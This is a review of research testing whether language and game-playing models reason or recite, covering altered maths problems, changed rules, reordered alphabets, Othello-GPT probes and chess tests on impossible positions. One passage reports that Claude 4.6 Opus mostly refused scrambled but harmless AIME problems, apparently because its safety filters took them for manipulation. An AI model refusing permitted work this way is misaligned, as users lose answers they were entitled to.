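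Yang and colleagues conclude that models are weak even on numbers in a range similar to GSM8K's. But about half the numbers in GSM8K have a single digit, compared with 9 of the 99 numbers from 1 to 99, so even the easier set is harder than the originals. The originals also come from the part of GSM8K that developers are meant to train on, which probably raises the baseline scores.

### Alice in Wonderland problems

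New values can lead models to make errors even when the numbers are small. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of values for N and M, none above 7, and asked each model every question at least 30 times.

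A June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one pair of values and almost always right on another. The pattern was the same with three kinds of prompt, including one that told the model to think carefully. The researchers repeated each question many times, so occasional slips cannot explain the difference.

Three control questions about the same family help to locate the failure:

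- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, which requires an understanding of the family but no arithmetic.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, which requires an addition.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, so the model must count Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters.

The models solved the control problems with all four pairs of values, so they could read the numbers, add them and recognise that Alice is a girl. The remaining step was to work out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, which is part of formulating the problem. The controls don't explain why one pair of small numbers should make this step easier than another.

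Nezhurina and colleagues found that reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better, but on some versions of the problem their accuracy still varied strongly with the numbers. Success on a well-known puzzle can also come from training on it. Llama 3.1 8B went from zero to strong performance after the researchers trained it on Alice problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions published before its release than on later ones, possibly because the earlier ones were in its training data.

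### Automatic numeric remapping

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (June 2026), Barker, Lakha and colleagues tested newer models on GSM8K with small numbers. They used an automatic process instead of handmade templates. A language model writes each problem's solution as a formula, chooses new values and lists the words to replace. A program then makes the replacements and calculates the new answer from the formula.

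In one original question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the new version, she sells clips to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36. The researchers changed only questions that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had answered correctly, and discarded any new version that failed their automatic checks.

| Model | GSM8K originals | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
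|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

MAWPS and MultiArith contain shorter and more regular word problems, and new numbers barely affected accuracy on them. On GSM8K, Barker and colleagues report drops of 12, 19 and 26 points, measured from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all the source questions.

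This overstates the drops for the other two models, which had not solved them all. DeepSeek-R1 answered 1,659 of the 2,000 originals correctly, so it solved at most 88% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. Gemma 4 solved at most 86%. If the questions that passed the checks were typical of those 1,885, the real drops were at most about 7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for Gemma 4. They could be larger if the questions that passed were easier than the rest.

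Even the 12-point figure for GPT-OSS is uncertain. Some of its original correct answers may have been lucky, and it might have missed a few of those questions on a second attempt. Faulty new questions could also have contributed to it, because only 39% of the GSM8K questions passed the checks, compared with over 93% in the other two collections. The checks were automatic, and an old number or phrase is easier to miss in a long question. Counting the questions that all three models missed would help separate faulty questions from faulty reasoning.

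### A check on wording alone

New numbers also change the text a model reads, so part of any drop might come from unfamiliar text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numbers, logic and answers of problems from two years of the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and changes only how the problems are written. Its 13 transformations include reversing the word order, adding "not not" before adjectives and numbers, and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explains how to undo any transformation that needs decoding.

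| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron 7B | 53% |

Claude's drop is mostly due to refusals to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flag scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. The open models Qwen3 and Nemotron did try to answer but often failed.

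These transformations change the text much more than new numbers do, and most also require the model to decode it. Gemini solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of what Gemini would lose from a new name or number in ordinary prose. Still, the drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini were small, so slightly unfamiliar wording is unlikely to cause a large drop in either model. For weaker open models, a tester who changes the numbers still needs a comparison in which only the wording changes.

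## Existing models given problems with a new method or new rules

The usual method for solving a problem still works when only the numbers change, but an equally small edit of another kind can make it fail, so a model that repeats the method gives a wrong answer. Researchers have tried such edits on competition mathematics problems. They have also changed rules that solvers normally take for granted, such as counting in base ten or the order of the alphabet.

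### MATH-Perturb

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 problems at the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection taken from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways. The simple edit, usually a change of numbers, keeps the method of solution, while the hard edit makes the original method fail. Both edits change as little text as possible. They also change the answer, so a model that recites the original answer is always wrong.

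In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three. Ten of these groups sit in consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third, so the second must sit between the other two. Order now matters, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. The second presenter can take any of ten seats, and there are two ways to place the others, which gives 20 successful outcomes. The answer is 20/720 = 1/36.

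Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that all three must sit together, then answered 1/12. It left out the condition that the person in the middle presents second, which is true in only a third of the cases. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and this mistake accounted for 30% of its failures. The edit adds only one small step, so difficulty is a weak explanation for the mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. In the last two columns of the table, the prompt also contained the original problem and its solution.

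| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Simple edit, solution shown | Hard edit, solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 94.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 77.1% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 83.2% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 36.6% | 10.8% |
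| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 11.1% | 3.6% |

o1-mini was about as accurate on the simple edits as on the original problems, but 16 points less accurate on the hard edits. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 5 points on the simple edits and 28 on the hard ones. MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, lost most of its score even on the simple edits. It had solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set, so it had probably memorised many of the training problems. The stronger models did about equally well on both sets.

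Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every case. The scores therefore measure how well a model finds a method by reasoning in text. If a model had ordinary tools, its score might drop much less.

### What the original solution and the errors reveal

Including a worked solution to the original problem in the prompt should help with the simple edits, and it raised Claude's score on them by 25 points. Most models gained little on the hard edits, where new failures offset many of the new successes. GPT-4o solved 41 hard problems that it had failed without the solution, but failed 31 that it had solved. For o1-mini both numbers were 24, so its score did not change.

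Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to models following the original solution where it no longer applies. Some of the losses are probably chance, since a model can pass and fail the same problem on different attempts, as Claude did with the round table. Models also did better with the original solution than with a random worked example from the same subject, which gave scores of 37.3% for GPT-4o and 76.0% for o1-mini on the hard edits. Even if the original solution misleads models on some problems, its overall effect is slightly positive.

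The researchers then inspected errors from two models, apparently 20 from each. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation, meaning that the model kept an old assumption or applied an old technique without checking that it still fitted. In one such case, the original problem was to find all integers n that satisfy an equation, and the edited one was to find the smallest integer that satisfies a similar equation. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found the solutions 10 and 13 but reported both instead of only 10, a failure in reading the question or reporting the answer.

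Huang and colleagues expect memorisation to become the main bottleneck as models improve, because it makes up a larger share of the errors of the stronger model, o1-mini. But o1-mini also made fewer errors, failing 56 hard edits after solving the original or the simple version, compared with 115 for Claude. If the inspected errors were typical of these, memorisation caused about 22 of o1-mini's failures and 29 of Claude's. That is roughly 8 of the 16 points that o1-mini lost and 10 of the 26 that Claude lost. Samples of 20 are too small for precise figures, but they suggest that a large part of each model's loss had other causes.

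A more specific sign of template use is a wrong answer that would be correct for the original problem. o1-mini gave such an answer in 9 of its 60 errors on the hard edits and in none of its 14 errors on the simple ones.

### Separating a new method from extra difficulty

The obvious alternative explanation is that the edited problems are harder. Huang and colleagues define a hard edit as one that requires deeper understanding and harder skills, so the extra difficulty is deliberate. For example, their annotators raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for the solver to list every case.

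Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, show how far difficulty can lower scores when nobody sets out to defeat a particular method. They had 35 models answer 2,000 questions and fitted the simplest formula of item response theory:

- probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here θ is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The researchers used the estimates to train a program that ranks questions by difficulty. They then trained a language model to rewrite problems, rewarding it when the new version ranked as harder and another model judged the answer correct. On rewritten competition problems, accuracy fell by an average of 21.7% of its original level, and even GPT-5 did worse.

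Li and colleagues interpret this as a lack of robustness. It supports the difficulty objection at least as well, because o1-mini lost only 17% of its original accuracy on the hard edits in MATH-Perturb. The ranking cannot show which interpretation is right, though, because item response theory counts unfamiliarity as difficulty.

A better test changes the answer while keeping the difficulty the same. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) comes close. It uses stories that test reasoning about what other people think and want, and changes a word, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer flips. Strictly speaking, this replaces a value, but it tests whether a model still gives the familiar answer when that answer is no longer correct. Models trained on example answers lost 14% to 17%. Models trained by reinforcement learning lost 5% to 8%, and most of their remaining errors came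 from edits that had left the answer unclear.

Logic puzzles allow similar control over the structure itself. Take four conditions on two statements, A and B:

1. A or B
2. A or not B
3. Not A or B
4. Not A or not B

Two logic puzzles can look almost identical even though only one has a solution. No choice of true and false for A and B satisfies all four of the conditions "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". If the last "not" is deleted, all four hold when A and B are both true. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles of this type from a graph of which statements imply which, so it can vary what makes a puzzle solvable separately from its length, its wording and the order of its conditions.

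Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the idea more broadly with a system called X-RAY. It uses formal verification tools to generate and check problems that differ in controlled ways, such as the number of reasoning steps or how the conditions interact.

Some added conditions create more work without requiring a new method, which makes them useful controls for difficulty. For example, 28 positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the digits must also never decrease from left to right, 12 remain. A solver who has listed the 28 can cross out the 16 that break the added rule.

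One extra condition can still lower performance substantially. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) added one-line constraints to planning problems, such as moving blocks into a required arrangement. The performance of the strongest model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, fell by around 30%. A constraint can rule out the usual plan and also make the shortest valid plan longer, so, as with the hard edits in MATH-Perturb, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from needing a new method and how much from the problems being harder.

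### Familiar tasks under different rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of a task, whereas the hard edits change a problem but keep the rules of mathematics. The paper treats the correct answer as a function of the input x and the world w, the set of rules in force. Ordinary tests change x, but the paper's 11 counterfactual tasks change w and state the new rule in the prompt.

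Addition in base 9 is the simplest case. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine. In 14 + 25, the right-hand column adds up to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1, and the answer is 40 instead of 39.

A model might fail because it did not understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, because in base 9, 20 follows 18.

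The table shows six of the tasks for a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which the prompt told to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict the output of a Python program | Lists number their items from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
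| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | A reversed rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 barely beat chance there. It passed most of the checks, so misunderstanding the rule cannot explain most of the drops in accuracy. In base 9, a model that had a 90% chance of getting each column right would still solve about 81% of two-column sums. The checks do not show that the model can apply the rule repeatedly in a longer calculation, where it might make mistakes.

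Wu and colleagues concede that the changed tasks may be harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. They point out, though, that a model that needs the extra step may have learned the tune only in its usual key.

GPT-4's scores in different number bases follow how often a base appears in ordinary text and code more closely than how far it is from base 10. It scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, both common in computing, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Difficulty does not explain these differences very well, since bases 9 and 11 are each one step from base 10, while base 16 needs six extra digits.

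GPT-4 did much better in base 9 when the prompt included 16 worked examples. It solved 88% of the sums, and the gap to base 10 fell from about 60 points to 12. This improvement means that the model could carry out most of the procedure but did not do so reliably when given only the rule, though Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that extra examples were helping less and less. They conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist, partly because models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones.

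### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

Critics of GPT-3 and GPT-4 used a similar comprehension check in the dispute over letter strings, where Webb and colleagues had attributed GPT-4's failures to counting. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers gave GPT models an invented alphabet and asked which letter follows a given one. The models usually answered correctly, so they had understood the new order.

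This weakens the counting explanation but doesn't refute it, because a full problem can require several steps along the alphabet. In the harder version, letters move two places instead of one. If the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j, then x y l k becomes x y l b, and b f z t should become b f z j. A model that correctly gives n as the letter after t may still miscount when it has to move two places to j.

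Webb and colleagues also found that 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of human errors in one of the critics' own studies. A model that often finds a valid but unintended rule is doing some kind of analogical reasoning. Their evidence on code is more limited, since they tested GPT-4 with code on only 120 problems.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models, with 600 problems for each distance.

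| Model | Letters move one place | Letters move two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% on the two-place version. GPT-5.4 has essentially solved a task on which GPT-4 did poorly, but not every recent model has. Several did worst at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. In the two-place version, Kimi K3 solved 48% of these problems, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8 3%. A solver has to check the position of every letter to find the wrong one, so these results fit the counting explanation. Long and colleagues caution that accuracy alone cannot establish the cause.

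Long and colleagues did not include matching problems in the normal alphabet, so their study measures ability rather than an accuracy gap. They also used only one reordered alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023, so it may be in newer models' training data. They do not say whether the models could run code, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 overcame the counting problem in text or with a tool.

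### Arithmetic with a hidden or stated rule

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between inferring a changed rule from examples and applying one that the prompt states. It takes short calculations from GSM8K and alters the arithmetic in nine ways. Some changes are simple, such as adding 5 to every result, while others take several steps. Under one rule, the solver reverses the digits of each number, calculates, and reverses the digits of the result. The sum 123 + 10 then becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223.

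A program generates the questions when the test begins, so models cannot have memorised them. A model that ignores the new rule and uses normal arithmetic would still get about 20% of the questions right by coincidence.

| Model | 8 examples, no rule | 512 examples, no rule | Rule, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.4% | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
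| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |

For every model here except GPT-5, a one-line statement of the rule helped more than 512 examples. Gangloff and Hůla found the opposite for new rules in their small network, which had never been trained on ordinary text.

When Qwen2.5 72B had few examples, it often gave the answer from normal arithmetic. With more examples it did this less, but it more often tried to apply the changed rule and got it wrong, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a shift from ignoring the rule to attempting it. On the rules for swapping and reversing digits, the model often went back to normal arithmetic even after 512 examples.

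Some errors may come from unclear rules. The hint in one sample prompt is that the digits 1 and 7 "were exchanged", which doesn't specify whether to exchange them in the result as well. Another sample under the same rule calculates 10 × 3 as 70 × 3 = 210, but the paper's definition requires exchanging the digits in the result too, which gives 270. If the real test had similar ambiguities, they could explain part of GPT-5's improvement from 83.7% to 96.4% when it had examples as well as the rule.

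Practice at normal mathematics did not help, and may have hurt. Given 64 examples but no stated rule, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%. The version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would have scored by ignoring the rule. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the general version to infer the changed rules. When they left one rule out of the training and tested the model on it, accuracy rose by 31 points for the rule that reverses the sign of the result, rose by less than one point for the rule that keeps only a remainder, and fell by 26 points for the rule that swaps digits.

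### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could strengthen a model's general reasoning or only its use of the usual methods. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train two small Qwen2.5 models on MATH, then tested them on problems in which a false rule replaces a real one. In one example, the solver must add and subtract before multiplying and dividing, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14.

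Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. In one of their examples, the model completely ignored the new order of operations.

The published comparison does not show whether reinforcement learning made the models more rigid, less rigid or neither, because it does not include their scores before training. After training, the larger model still solved 41% of the altered problems, and an answer counted as correct only if it used the new rule and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems, and human reviewers judged 5% of a sample unsolvable and 7% ambiguous, which could account for a few points of the 34-point gap.

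Chen and colleagues did compare trained and untrained models in a different experiment. They trained the models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on progressively less similar sets. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The smaller model gained 2 points and lost 4. Each set had only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems. The evidence that the gains faded is therefore stronger than the evidence that training did harm.

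Other studies found that reinforcement learning transfers better than training on example answers. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning fell about half as much as those of the others when a word reversed the correct answer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) trained models on questions about what a program would have done if one of its inputs had been different. Reinforcement learning improved their performance on new kinds of program and on similar questions in mathematics, but training on a stronger model's answers did not. These questions test causal reasoning and do not replace any rules, so the results do not contradict the scores Chen and colleagues report. But they do make it harder to blame those scores on reinforcement learning in general.

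### FrontierMath and unsolved problems

Most of the scores on problems that defeat a known method or change the rules come from models that were out of date by late 2026. Huang and colleagues tested no models later than those of early 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The best score when that tier appeared in July 2025 was about 5%. Models were also solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong author djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

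Some of the older models in MATH-Perturb failed because they lacked the deeper methods that the hard edits required. A model that can solve research problems is unlikely to lack the methods for a high-school competition. If a leading model of late 2026 failed the round-table problem, it would more likely have overlooked a condition than lacked the necessary mathematics.

The successes are much weaker evidence of whether such a model notices a small edit. An open problem has no published solution for the model to repeat. The round-table problem is almost the same as a well-known problem, so a model may give the familiar answer by mistake. A model could be excellent at finding new methods when it knows it needs one and still use an old method when a problem looks routine.

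The amount of effort also differs. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer then checked the proof. With many attempts and a reliable checker, a bad habit does little harm. A model that misread an edited problem half the time would almost certainly solve it within ten independent attempts, and the checker would discard the wrong answers. But a user who asked only once would get a wrong answer half the time.

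## Inputs that could never arise naturally

A model can sometimes solve a problem by recalling similar ones. Recall helps much less with a combination that could never arise naturally, because no real event could have put a similar case into the training data. A correct answer on such an input is therefore better evidence that the model has learned the mechanisms. Board games suit these tests well because their rules determine the legal moves for any arrangement of pieces, even one that no game could produce.

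An impossible input differs from a possible one that researchers have removed from training, as Gangloff and Hůla did with pairs of rules. A chess player can have three queens, for example, because a pawn can become a queen by reaching the far side of the board. If researchers delete every position with extra queens, the training data still contain the positions just before a pawn becomes a queen. Fifteen knights on one side are impossible, because each player starts with two knights and eight pawns and so can never have more than ten knights.

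*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, without any games that began with one particular opening move. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games with that opening, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. It could not have memorised these games, but different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so it may have trained on games that passed through the same boards. Testing the network on a board that no legal game can reach rules this out.

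### Reading and editing a board inside Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is only a list of squares, such as "F4, D3", without the board or the rules.

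Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network keeps track of the board. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and predicts whether a given square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. These probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later got linear probes to work by labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

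A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to see whether the predicted moves would change too:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square to alter, for example from white to black.
2. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the altered board.
3. They let the next layer run, adjusted its activations in the same way, and continued to the last layer.

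Each small step follows the formula

- new x = x − α × (the gradient of L with respect to x)

Here x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. Training uses the same method to change a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activations change.

One edit is not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still contain information about the original board. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that several layers build up the board while also using it to make predictions.

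Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top eight predictions. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error.

| Average errors per board | Reachable boards | Unreachable boards |
|---|---|---|
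| Without the edit | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| With the edit | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Every wrong prediction counts as two errors, because an illegal move takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.06 errors therefore means that at least 97% of the unreachable boards had none. There were fairly few errors without the edit, because altering one disc changes only one or two of the legal moves on average. The edit still removed nearly all of them, and unreachable boards were no harder than reachable ones.

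### What the edit leaves out

No legal sequence of moves leads to an unreachable board, so Li and colleagues could not give the network such a board through its normal input. Their edit to the network's internal board skips the step that works out the board from the moves, and tests only how the network predicts moves from that board. The network might still work out the wrong board from an unusual game.

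Chess provides some evidence of this weakness. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attempts to provoke illegal moves from networks trained on chess games. These succeeded significantly more often when the games opened with 10 to 30 random but legal moves per player. The paper concludes that the networks had not learned the true rules, but they might instead have lost track of the board.

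Singh and colleagues suggest why Othello-GPT can still find legal moves on impossible boards. They found that short logical rules give a good description of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of its layers. Such a rule might check that one square is empty, the next square on a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own. If so, a move to the empty square is legal whatever the rest of the board looks like. An unreachable board that differs from a real one by a single disc still consists mostly of familiar lines. Othello-GPT's success therefore shows that it can apply familiar local rules on an impossible board, which is less demanding than handling a board on which every part is unfamiliar.

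The edit also tests only the next move. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the same random games. Fewer than 0.1% of the models' predictions were illegal when they had to predict one move, but the error rate was 2.8% to 6.2% when they had to predict two in a row.

### Games that leave part of the rule open

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) repeated the Othello experiment and used an exhaustive search to determine which altered boards were reachable. They also trained networks on simpler versions of the game. The table shows results for an editing method in which a second network converts the altered board into activations that replace the original ones at one layer. The score runs from −1, when the predictions still match the original board, to +1, when they match the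 altered one.

| Rules of the game | Reachable boards | Unreachable boards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.83 | +0.79 |
| Discs go next to a disc of the same colour; trapped discs change colour | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| Discs go next to a disc of the same colour; no disc changes colour | None | −0.03 |
| Standard placement; no disc changes colour | None | −0.93 |

In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's position always determines its colour. A network can predict every move in the training games without representing colour separately from position. The mechanism still gives one right answer when a disc's colour is switched, but the training games never include such a board. The network therefore could not have learned the answer from them, just as nobody could learn the price of a 1,400 kg parcel from invoices that stop at 40 kg. Its failure on the altered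 board is not evidence of poor reasoning.

The third row's score instead reflects a failure to write the impossible board into the network. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the editing method to a single point in the game, its score rose from −0.03 to +0.86 on boards that were just as unreachable. The network could use an impossible board, so a failed edit does not show that a network lacks the rule.

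They also checked whether the method simply recalled similar boards. In the standard game, they replaced the network's activations with the average from the ten most similar training boards. This scored −0.09, compared with +0.81 for the second network.

### Legal moves and good moves in chess

A chess network can receive a strange position as ordinary input, so testing it on one also tests how it reads the position. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each paired with the best move according to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The network reads the position as a line of text and chooses one of 1,968 moves, without being restricted to legal ones.

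Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed all positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these positions and on stranger ones.

| Test positions | Possible in ordinary chess? | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
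| Ordinary | Yes | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces | Yes, but removed from training | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | Yes, but removed from training | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Pieces rearranged behind the starting pawns | No | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Crowded with knights and rooks | Some are | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The crowded boards have two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights. White can have up to ten knights by promoting every pawn, so some of these boards are impossible and others are possible but very unlikely. No board has more than 184 legal moves, so a random choice from the 1,968 moves would be legal less than 10% of the time. The network's choices were legal 90.2% of the time, which is good evidence that it learned how the pieces move.

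The network was much worse at choosing among the legal moves. A board with nine knights and three rooks has very roughly 70 legal moves, so picking one at random would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and one of its top ten about 14% of the time. The network did hardly better. Matching Stockfish is a harsh standard, because many moves win when one side has a dozen extra pieces, but the scores give no sign that the network had a useful strategy.

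The rearranged starting positions are impossible but much easier. Only pawns and knights can move, which leaves at most 20 legal moves, and the pawn moves are the same as in an ordinary game. The 97.0% figure is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears.

The network also did well on 1,000 puzzles with the removed kinds of position. It matched Stockfish on 67.7% of them, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles, which have one clearly best move. Only four of its moves were illegal, and each moved a pinned piece, which has to stay put because it shields the king from attack. Whether a piece is pinned can depend on pieces on the other side of the board, whereas an Othello move can be legal because of a single short line of discs.

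### A new start and a new objective

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games of two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the pieces but keeps the aim of the game, so it is a value change. Horde is also a structure change, because it alters how a player wins. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all, while White still wins by checkmate.

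| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Score against five weakened engines | 61% | 36% | 15% |

The score counts a draw as half a win. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the Horde opponents were versions of a different program, and the last two scores are not strictly comparable. The pattern still resembles the result on crowded boards, in that legality held up much better than the quality of play.

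Horde changes the objective but also fills the board with pawns, so it does not isolate the effect of the new objective. The network won 31 of 250 games as White, with the usual aim, and 45 of 250 as Black, with the new one. (The paper's text gives 76 for Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) The engines also won more often as Black when they played one another, so the difference may come from Black's advantage in the game. The network's input contains only the position, so it had no information that the objective had changed. Its Horde score therefore measures how well ordinary chess play works in a different game, and is little evidence of whether the network could follow a new objective if someone stated it.

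### General language models on random boards

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave general language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 500 positions of each of three kinds: well-known openings, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with pieces scattered at random. Many of the scattered boards are impossible or extremely unlikely in play.

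All the models suggested illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar, although the rules stayed the same. With little or no written reasoning, the quality of their moves fell to the level of random play. However, the random player chose only legal moves, while an illegal move by a model received the same penalty as losing the game, so a model's average could fall to the random level even if its legal moves were better than random.

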